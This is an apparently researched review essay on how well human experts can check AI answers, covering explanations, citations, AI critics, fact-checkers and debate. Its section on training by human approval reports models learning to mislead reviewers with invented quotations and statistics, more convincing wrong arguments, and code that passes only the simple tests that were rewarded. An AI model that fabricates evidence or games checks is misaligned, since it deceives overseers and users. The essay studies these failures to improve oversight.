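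Whether an explanation allows verification depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify the answer. Highlighting works less well when the question is whether a film review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the program classifies a review as positive and highlights a passage in which the reviewer is stunned by the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible.

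An explanation that does allow verification can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she can accept those and classify the other images herself. Her expected accuracy is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

This is better than either of them alone, a result that researchers call complementary performance.

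As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 experiments, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score. In most of the 24, the explanations showed which features had influenced the AI's prediction of, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend.

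The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. For example, two of the experiments gave people written reasons for answers to long multiple-choice tasks. Fok and Weld counted the reasons as verifiable only in the experiment where people could interact with the system, which was also the one that went well. If "allows verification" just means that the explanation helped, the thesis is true by definition. It makes a prediction only when someone can classify the explanation in advance. That is possible for the dabigatran dose, because anyone can see beforehand that a pharmacist can check the clearance figure and the label.

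Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, whether an explanation can be verified matters more than whether it is faithful, which fits the pharmacist's check of the dose. A complete list of a large statistical model's numerical weights would be faithful but useless to someone making one decision. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help with other tasks, such as finding faults in a model or predicting whether it will work on new cases.

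### Heatmaps and biased advice

A common explanation in medical imaging is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that contributed most to an AI program's output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from bad advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Using the patients' symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

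In some cases the clinicians also saw predictions from an ordinary model, and in others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians received heatmaps with the predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

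| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. So the trial doesn't show that heatmaps helped, although a moderate benefit is still possible.

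Fok and Weld's thesis may explain the small effect. A clinician who noticed that the colours lay on the bones had a reason to distrust the prediction, but she still didn't know whether the patient had pneumonia. A model can be right for the wrong reason, so she would have had to make the diagnosis herself from the X-ray and the laboratory results. She would also have had to know what the colours meant. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

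The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps also added little. The neurosurgeons' accuracy on 25 brain scans was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

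Language models can explain their answers in medical terms, which a doctor can check against her own knowledge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 radiologists in the United States in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from an educational series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case consisted of a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

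The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One had no AI advice. The others received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in one of three formats, with all its mistakes left in:

- a standard answer, which gave one diagnosis and at most a brief explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

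| | Standard answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
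| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without AI. It also did 7.2 points better than the group with the standard answer, though the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and override GPT-4's errors.

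The radiologists' responses to wrong advice give this conclusion little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with the standard answer (30.6%). The group sizes imply that, across all wrong diagnoses, they followed 28 of 92 (30%) when given the reasoning and 34 of 120 (28%) when given the standard answer.

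Mistakes in GPT-4's reasoning didn't seem to make them less likely to accept its diagnoses either. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. Some of them may have noticed a faulty step and then confirmed the diagnosis from the scan. But if they had based their decisions on checking the steps, they should have agreed with GPT-4 less often when its reasoning was wrong.

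The reasoning looks much better when compared with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. The difference may be due more to problems with the list than to benefits of the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. That can't be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. The radiologists may have taken the order as a recommendation.

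Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15 when asked to reason step by step. That extra right answer could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to about five percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit from the reasoning when they used a statistical model to adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer.

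Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction removes the cases in which the AI advice made the most difference. It also leaves few AI errors to study, since the radiologists could hardly have scored around 90% in these cases if GPT-4 had often been wrong. The comparison therefore mostly shows how they responded to correct advice.

Compared with the standard answer, the reasoning somewhat increased the radiologists' agreement with right diagnoses and left their agreement with wrong ones about the same. Pure persuasion would have increased both, so it doesn't fit the results either. The reasoning may have modestly helped the radiologists tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, but this is uncertain. The two groups had 23 and 24 members, and GPT-4 made only four or five wrong diagnoses in each format. When the researchers controlled for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage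 over the standard answer was significant only at the 10% level.

GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so an explanation can raise doctors' accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often when it is right.

### What doctors do with citations

A citation should be easier to verify than a chain of reasoning, because it points to something outside the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use citations. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers questions, showing the passages it relied on. In the study with doctors, CORA searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and an open model, Llama-4 Scout, wrote the answers.

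Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists or doctors with several years' experience in the field, answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Nearly five times as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

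Overall, the adoption and resistance rates were both about 64%. They were very different when Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance rate | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

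When a source seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians adopted right answers more often and resisted wrong ones much less often. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer of their own in 15 of 23 decisions.

Those cells are small. The 95% confidence intervals for the two resistance rates run from 17% to 53% and from 79% to 100%. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

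The researchers also didn't assign support at random. Physicians judged the sources after they had seen CORA's answer, and a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to find support for CORA's. In that case, her doubt would explain both her rating and her switch to CORA's answer. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so we can't tell from the study how much the citations contributed to the gain in accuracy. Some physicians might have corrected themselves just because they had a second look at the question.

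### How good a test is a supporting citation?

Suppose a physician checks citations and flags every answer for which she finds no supporting source. The study's counts can be used to estimate how well this would detect errors. CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians found no supporting source for 46 of those, a catch rate of 50%, but for the other 46 they found a source that seemed to support the answer. They also found no supporting source for about 122 of the 644 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 19%. Among the answers that passed the check, 8% were wrong, compared with 12.5% of all answers.

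A cited passage can look right because it is about the right disease or drug, even if it doesn't establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer appear verifiable. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians were right 48 times before they saw its answer and 31 times afterwards.

In the other 44 of those decisions, the physician had also started with a wrong answer. None of these decisions ended with the right answer, so CORA's sources apparently did not help the physicians correct their mistakes. By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that lay people interpreting radiology reports sometimes moved from a wrong judgement to the right one after they saw the explanation for a wrong AI prediction.

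Physicians who gave up a right answer may still have acted reasonably. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI system appropriately. Judged by outcome, accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. Judged by strategy, it is appropriate to rely on whoever is more likely to be right. In decisions where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when a source seemed to support its answer and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. A physician who accepted every answer from CORA would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help.

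That strategy works only while the system is more accurate than the doctor, and nobody had told the physicians how accurate CORA was. It also means relying on the system's track record. A hospital that expects its doctors to catch the remaining errors needs them to decide correctly when CORA is wrong, but the citations did not protect the physicians from error in those cases.

The study also limited how far the physicians could check the answers. Chanda and colleagues hid the titles of the sources, highlighted the sentences that seemed relevant, and asked participants not to look anything up. The physicians could compare a passage with the answer, but they couldn't read the rest of the guideline or search for a source that contradicted it, as the pharmacist who opens the dabigatran label can. The study therefore measures how well doctors judge excerpts that a system has chosen for them. Many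 busy users probably treat citations this way, but the study doesn't measure what a full check of the sources would achieve.

To separate these effects, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the answer and the evidence independently. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no sources.

### Length and a confident tone

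Explanations and citations can make an answer seem more plausible even if the reader can't use them to check anything. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations increased people's trust in AI answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those participants were not experts, but explanations may sway doctors similarly. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

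*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of an explanation's length. The researchers recruited 301 people online, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects of the questions. Participants read an AI system's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how confident it sounded. The shortest version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

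Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one more likely to be correct 54% of the time after long explanations and 57% after the bare statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This result may not apply to domain experts, who can use details in a long explanation that mean nothing to a layperson. The radiology trial suggests that length alone makes little difference to experts' accuracy. The lists of five diagnoses helped the least, although they were the longest advice, averaging 209 words compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasoning.

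Tone also strongly affected participants' trust, which was higher when an answer began with "I am sure" than with "I am not sure". In ordinary explanations, however, tone was apparently not a very good sign of whether the answer was right. The models calculate a probability for each answer, and this probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time.

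Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its probabilities by keeping only the responses that sounded uncertain when the model's probability was low and confident when it was high. With those responses, people's estimates followed the accuracy of the answers more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. An expert might know enough, and a well-founded warning could show her which answers to check fully. She wouldn't need to know how the model calculates the probability, only how often answers with a given probability have turned out to be right.

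### Training on human approval

Developers can also unintentionally make answers more plausible. One common method of training chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the training rewards those too.

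*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects human reviewers, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

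The researchers compared answers from before and after the training. To keep the comparison fair, they measured the catch rate on questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training signal | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions about a text, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53% | 30% |
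| Programs, passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

After the training, the models were barely better at the tasks, but reviewers approved their answers more often. The reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. They still used the full three minutes for the questions about texts, and for the programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests.

Before the training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which reviewers noticed easily. After it, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up quotations containing statistics, and a reviewer wrote that the statistics showed the answer to be correct. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on testing them with a few simple inputs.

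### The selection effect

No model has to intend to deceive anyone for this to happen. Any process that removes answers which look wrong will leave behind errors that look right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain obvious errors and 100 contain convincing ones. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the convincing ones. Training then removes 180 of the obvious errors. What this does to the reviewer's work depends on what replaces them:

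| | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Catch rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 100 | 67% | 100 |
| 180 obvious errors become right answers | 20 | 100 | 32% | 82 |
| 180 obvious errors become convincing errors | 20 | 280 | 25% | 226 |

The catch rate falls by more than half in both cases, although the reviewer is as skilled as before. She accepts fewer wrong answers than before if the training makes the model more accurate, but more than twice as many if it only makes the errors more convincing. The results of Wen and colleagues resemble the last row, since accuracy hardly changed. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a system has become more dangerous. The reviewer can't tell from her own experience which change has occurred, because in both cases she sees fewer obvious mistakes and has good reason to feel that the system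 has improved.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled reviewers far less often. But in the OpenAI experiment with provers and verifiers, rewarding correctness made solutions to mathematics problems harder for people to follow. Such training also requires questions whose answers somebody can establish independently, which excludes many diagnoses and forecasts.

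These reviewers were not domain experts and had little time, and the experiments used small models from 2023. The programming task also used an automatic substitute for human approval. The effect may therefore be much larger or smaller for a pharmacist using a current chatbot. Training on specialists' approval would still select errors in the same way, removing those the specialists notice and keeping those they miss. The radiology and dermatology studies can't measure this effect because neither compared the same model before and after such training.

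A check that goes beyond what the training rewarded can still find convincing errors. Some of the wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote for them but failed the task's own set, which averaged 34 tests. Training had rewarded the model only for passing the two simplest tests in that set, and reviewers tended to write similarly simple ones, so their tests missed errors that the harder tests caught. The model was in a similar position to a producer who knows in advance which column the checker will use in Freivalds' test.

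## Experiments in which experts get help with checking

Training on human approval tends to leave behind the errors that reviewers don't notice. To help reviewers find them, researchers have tried using a second AI model to look for mistakes in the first model's answer. A reviewer can use it without knowing how either model works, because a mistake is often easier to confirm than to find. For example, a pharmacist may not think to ask about dronedarone, but once the second model flags the drug, she can look up the combination in the dabigatran label. If the second model finds no mistakes, however, she still can't be sure the answer is right.

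### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Some AI systems search the web and write long reports on technical questions. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested how well specialists can check such reports. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, all of whom had published as first authors in their areas. Each student wrote six research questions for three AI systems to answer, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The test used 15 reports, which implies only about five specialists.

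One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. The researchers therefore selected about 40 sentences per report, favouring those important to the argument or marked as doubtful by an AI program. The specialists had to decide whether the scientific literature supported each sentence. The researchers already knew the correct labels for 143 of the 621 sentences and used these as hidden tests. The specialists knew that some sentences were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

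Of the 143 hidden sentences, 120 were false versions of sentences from the reports, altered by the researchers. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. In a third, they presented one of several factors in language learners' listening scores as the main factor. The other 23 were true, narrow statements, each with a supporting citation. About a month after the experiment, the specialists learned how the researchers had made the hidden sentences and agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

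Working without an AI checker, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. Someone who rejected every sentence without reading it would have scored 84%. Most of the specialists' 56 mistakes were missed errors. Only 23 sentences were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. They caught between 53% and 73% of the false sentences.

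The 60.8% is a poor guide to how often a specialist is right about an ordinary sentence. Of the sentences the researchers had not falsified, 27% were unsupported. A reviewer who caught 53% of the unsupported sentences and raised no false alarms would label 87% of them all correctly, but still miss almost half of the errors.

### How the audits worked

Huang and colleagues then gave the same specialists an AI checker. Each round of the audit had the same steps:

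1. The checker read the report, searched the literature, and produced its own label for each sentence, with reasons and evidence.
2. Where its label differed from the current one, the specialist compared the checker's evidence with the reasons for the current label.
3. She changed the label only if she found the checker's case stronger.
4. The revised labels became the starting point for the next round, which used a stronger checker.

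The first checker was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 running in a general-purpose search program. The second used the same model in DeepFact-Eval, a program that Huang and colleagues had designed for the task. It collects and summarises documents, queries each one for details that the summary may have left out, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. The third checker was DeepFact-Eval with the newer GPT-5. The specialists were told that both their own labels and the checkers' contained mistakes, but not how accurate the checkers were.

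Accuracy on the hidden sentences rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. After the first audit, the specialists still scored below the 84% they could have reached by rejecting everything. The workload fell from 621 sentences at the start to 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits, which together took about a third of the specialists' total time.

No comparison group rechecked the sentences without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. The researchers' table of outcomes, whose totals match the first audit, gives a better idea of what the checker contributed. The counts below follow from its percentages:

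| Specialist alone | Checker | Specialist after the audit | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The adoption rate was 80% (32 of 40) and the resistance rate was 83% (19 of 23). Both rates were about 64% in the dermatology study, where physicians saw only excerpts and could not look anything up. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but access to the sources may explain part of the gap.

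The specialists did more than defer to the checker. In the 63 cases where they disagreed with it, the checker was right 40 times, and the specialists' final ruling was right 51 times. Over all the hidden sentences, the specialists alone scored 60.8%, the checker alone about 73%, and the specialists with the checker 80.4%.

In one example from the study, a human reviewer overruled the checker, DeepFact-Eval. A report claimed that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because the cited paper, which it quoted accurately, described earlier work in those terms. The reviewer checked the earlier work and found that the cited paper had described it incorrectly, since it had used existing language models and trained no new one.

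### Errors that the expert and the checker share

After the first audit, 28 of the 143 labels were still wrong. In 16 of those cases, the specialist and the checker had both been wrong from the start. The specialists had little chance to correct these labels, because the procedure reopens a label only when the checker disagrees with it. Even a specialist who ruled correctly on every dispute would have gotten only 127 of the 143 labels correct, or 89%.

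The specialist and the first checker agreed on 80 hidden sentences, but both were wrong on 16 of them (20%), so their agreement was weaker evidence than it might seem. The final labels were right for 130 sentences, so the second and third audits must have corrected at least three of the 16 shared errors.

The specialists and the checker misjudged the same sentences no more often than chance would produce. The specialists misjudged 39% of the sentences and the checker misjudged 27%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would both have misjudged about 15 sentences, almost exactly the observed number. This is encouraging, but the result applies only to errors that researchers planted.

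Natural errors overlapped much more in the lung-pathology trial, where pathologists working alone were also wrong on at least 68% of the readings that the AI system got wrong. At that rate, the specialists in the DeepFact study would have shared about 26 errors with the checker, and perfect rulings could have raised accuracy in the first audit to only 82%.

In a pilot study for DeepFact, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without making the labels more accurate. Huang and colleagues also tested a rule that allowed a revision only if an AI auditor agreed with the human auditor. The rule raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the second audit but lowered it slightly in the third, apparently because it blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

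Clinical specialists and AI models can also judge the same answers quite differently. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), both compared pairs of answers to questions from clinical practice without knowing which system had written them. They generally agreed on which system was best but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its ranking had an average correlation of −0.2 with the specialists' ranking, where −1 means the reverse order and 1 means the same order. A panel of models did little better, at −0.07. This result is a reason to doubt that a panel of models can stand in for specialists, although the specialists' preferences don't prove which answers were correct.

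Shared errors can also make a checker look better than it is. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 expert-labelled sentences from an older collection called ExpertQA, and it disagreed with 90 of the labels. Experts who re-examined 30 of the disputed sentences, without seeing either label, agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. The original labels may well have been wrong, but the new experts were allowed to use search engines and language models, so they could have repeated the checker's mistakes.

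### When the critic raises false problems

An earlier OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), found a similar division of labour between people and an AI critic. It tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. Contractors put subtle errors into programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

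CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted errors than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the human reviews were short, and secondarily because the contractors didn't know some code libraries well and some errors were hard to catch. They note that better human reviewers surely exist.

Some of CriticGPT's objections were easy to test. One program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. A programmer can confirm this by creating a folder called "/safedir2" and using the program to open a file in it.

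But CriticGPT also invented errors and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real errors but also reported more false ones. When contractors edited a CriticGPT critique, the result was more complete than what they wrote alone, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own critiques, and it contained fewer false problems than those critiques. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mainly filtered CriticGPT's objections and did little to find what it had missed.

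McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low. CriticGPT probably found real faults, but the comparison doesn't show how many, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and a persuasive critique can also lower the rating of a good answer.

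A checker's false objections do the most harm to reviewers who are usually right. In the first DeepFact audit, the specialists corrected 32 of their 56 wrong labels (57%) and spoiled 4 of their 87 right ones (4.6%). Their accuracy improved because they had so many mistakes to correct. At the same rates, a specialist who mislabeled only 20 of 1,000 sentences would correct about 11 mistakes and introduce about 45 new ones. Corrections and new mistakes would balance at an initial error rate of about 7%. That estimate rests on only four spoiled labels, and a better checker would lower the threshold. A checker that helps a hospital's trainees may therefore not help its most reliable consultants.

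Checking the objections also takes expert time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent an average of about three hours per paper judging human and AI reviewers' criticisms of papers from the *Nature* family of journals.

Reviewers who skip the checking may all end up following the same critic. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a feasibility test in which four reviewers worked from a shared AI critique of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to show that the critique caused the convergence, and nobody knows which set of ratings was nearer the truth. But an editor would be wrong to treat the closer ratings as four independent judgements, because the reviewers shared a critique. The AI system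 found no faults in its own critique, but one reviewer who consulted the manuscript warned that the critique could be biased or insufficiently validated.

### Debates between two models

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. If one model leaves out evidence against its answer, the other can help its own case by presenting it.

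Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The AI models could read the story, but the human judges could not. In the debates, models argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, and 88% with a debate.

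The judges could also tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. In one version of the debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those judgements were correct. With AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive reduced it.

This result depended on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a model could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. The quotation tool proved only that a passage existed, but the opposing debater could add context by quoting the next paragraph. The physicians in the dermatology study had no such opponent when they read the excerpts CORA selected. In Khan's debates, judges most often chose the wrong answer because the debater defending the right one made a weak case, usually by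 choosing poor quotations.

The judges were not domain experts, and the models' advantage over them was access to a text. A doctor can normally read the patient's record but may lack the knowledge or time to interpret it. The comparison with a single adviser also favours debate. As Zhang and colleagues note, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge with a single adviser. But good models are wrong far less than half the time, so deferring to them works much better than it did in this experiment.

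*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case, where people knew that the model was right most of the time. The participants lacked specialist knowledge, and GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it freely. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second experiment, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

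Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They concluded that the participants had probably contributed knowledge that the model lacked. Someone who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can outperform it without being able to detect any of its errors. This gives domain experts an advantage over laypeople, but the advantage shrinks as models gain more of the experts' knowledge.

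More recent debate experiments use factual and scientific questions instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate again gave better results than a single adviser, and human judges reached 70.1% accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries and was designed to rule out judges who already knew the answers. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was far from statistically significant. The judges in these experiments lacked the relevant knowledge, so the results don't establish how much a debate would help a cardiologist with a cardiology question.

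### Evidence with and without a verdict

A specialist who accepts the label "unsupported" because the checker is usually right is relying on a second black box, and her decision is only as reliable as the checker. If she opens the cited paper and finds that it contradicts the sentence, she has verified the objection herself, and it no longer matters how the checker found the paper. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a checker presents its findings affects whether people rely on its label or examine the evidence.

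The Google DeepMind researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Their raters were online workers without special training in fact-checking. For each sentence, an AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. For the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

Raters' overall accuracy on these sentences improved significantly only when they saw the search results and quotations without the checker's reasoning or verdict. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the checker was right,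 but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed them.

Jain and colleagues also used the checker's confidence to decide which sentences people should examine. The checker alone was right about 87.7% of all sentences. When people judged the 280 doubtful ones by majority vote, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and when they also saw the search results and quotations, it rose to 91.3%. However, the checker's confident mistakes remain, because nobody examines those sentences.

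In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped them with the doubtful sentences. Their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and adding the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Experts who start with more skill may likewise gain little from a checker and be misled by its verdicts.

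The specialists in the DeepFact study also saw verdicts, but they resisted most of the wrong ones. Labelling every sentence before seeing the checker's findings may have protected them, as it may have protected the teachers in the EduPanel study. Huang and colleagues did not vary the order of these steps, so their study can't confirm this.

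## Evidence from real reviews: benchmarks, courts and mathematics

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what people should check and often warned them that some answers were wrong. Experts at work usually decide for themselves what to check. Records of real reviews give some idea of what they choose and what happens when they check too little. Few of these records include a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors there were.

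### What scientists check when nobody directs them

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center as they read a chatbot's answers about their own papers. Each participant chose three papers and wrote twelve questions, three about each paper and three about all of them. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model that was given relevant sentences from the papers and instructed to cite its sources. The participants first read the answers and commented aloud on any faults, then went through a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

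Without prompting, all ten participants compared the answers with their papers, looking closely at numbers, tables and equations. Every participant found an answer that misinterpreted a paper, and eight found one that missed the main point. But only one set out to check the references for errors. Others found false references by chance, for example when the chatbot got a participant's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight participants found invented citation details according to the study's table, although its text names only five.

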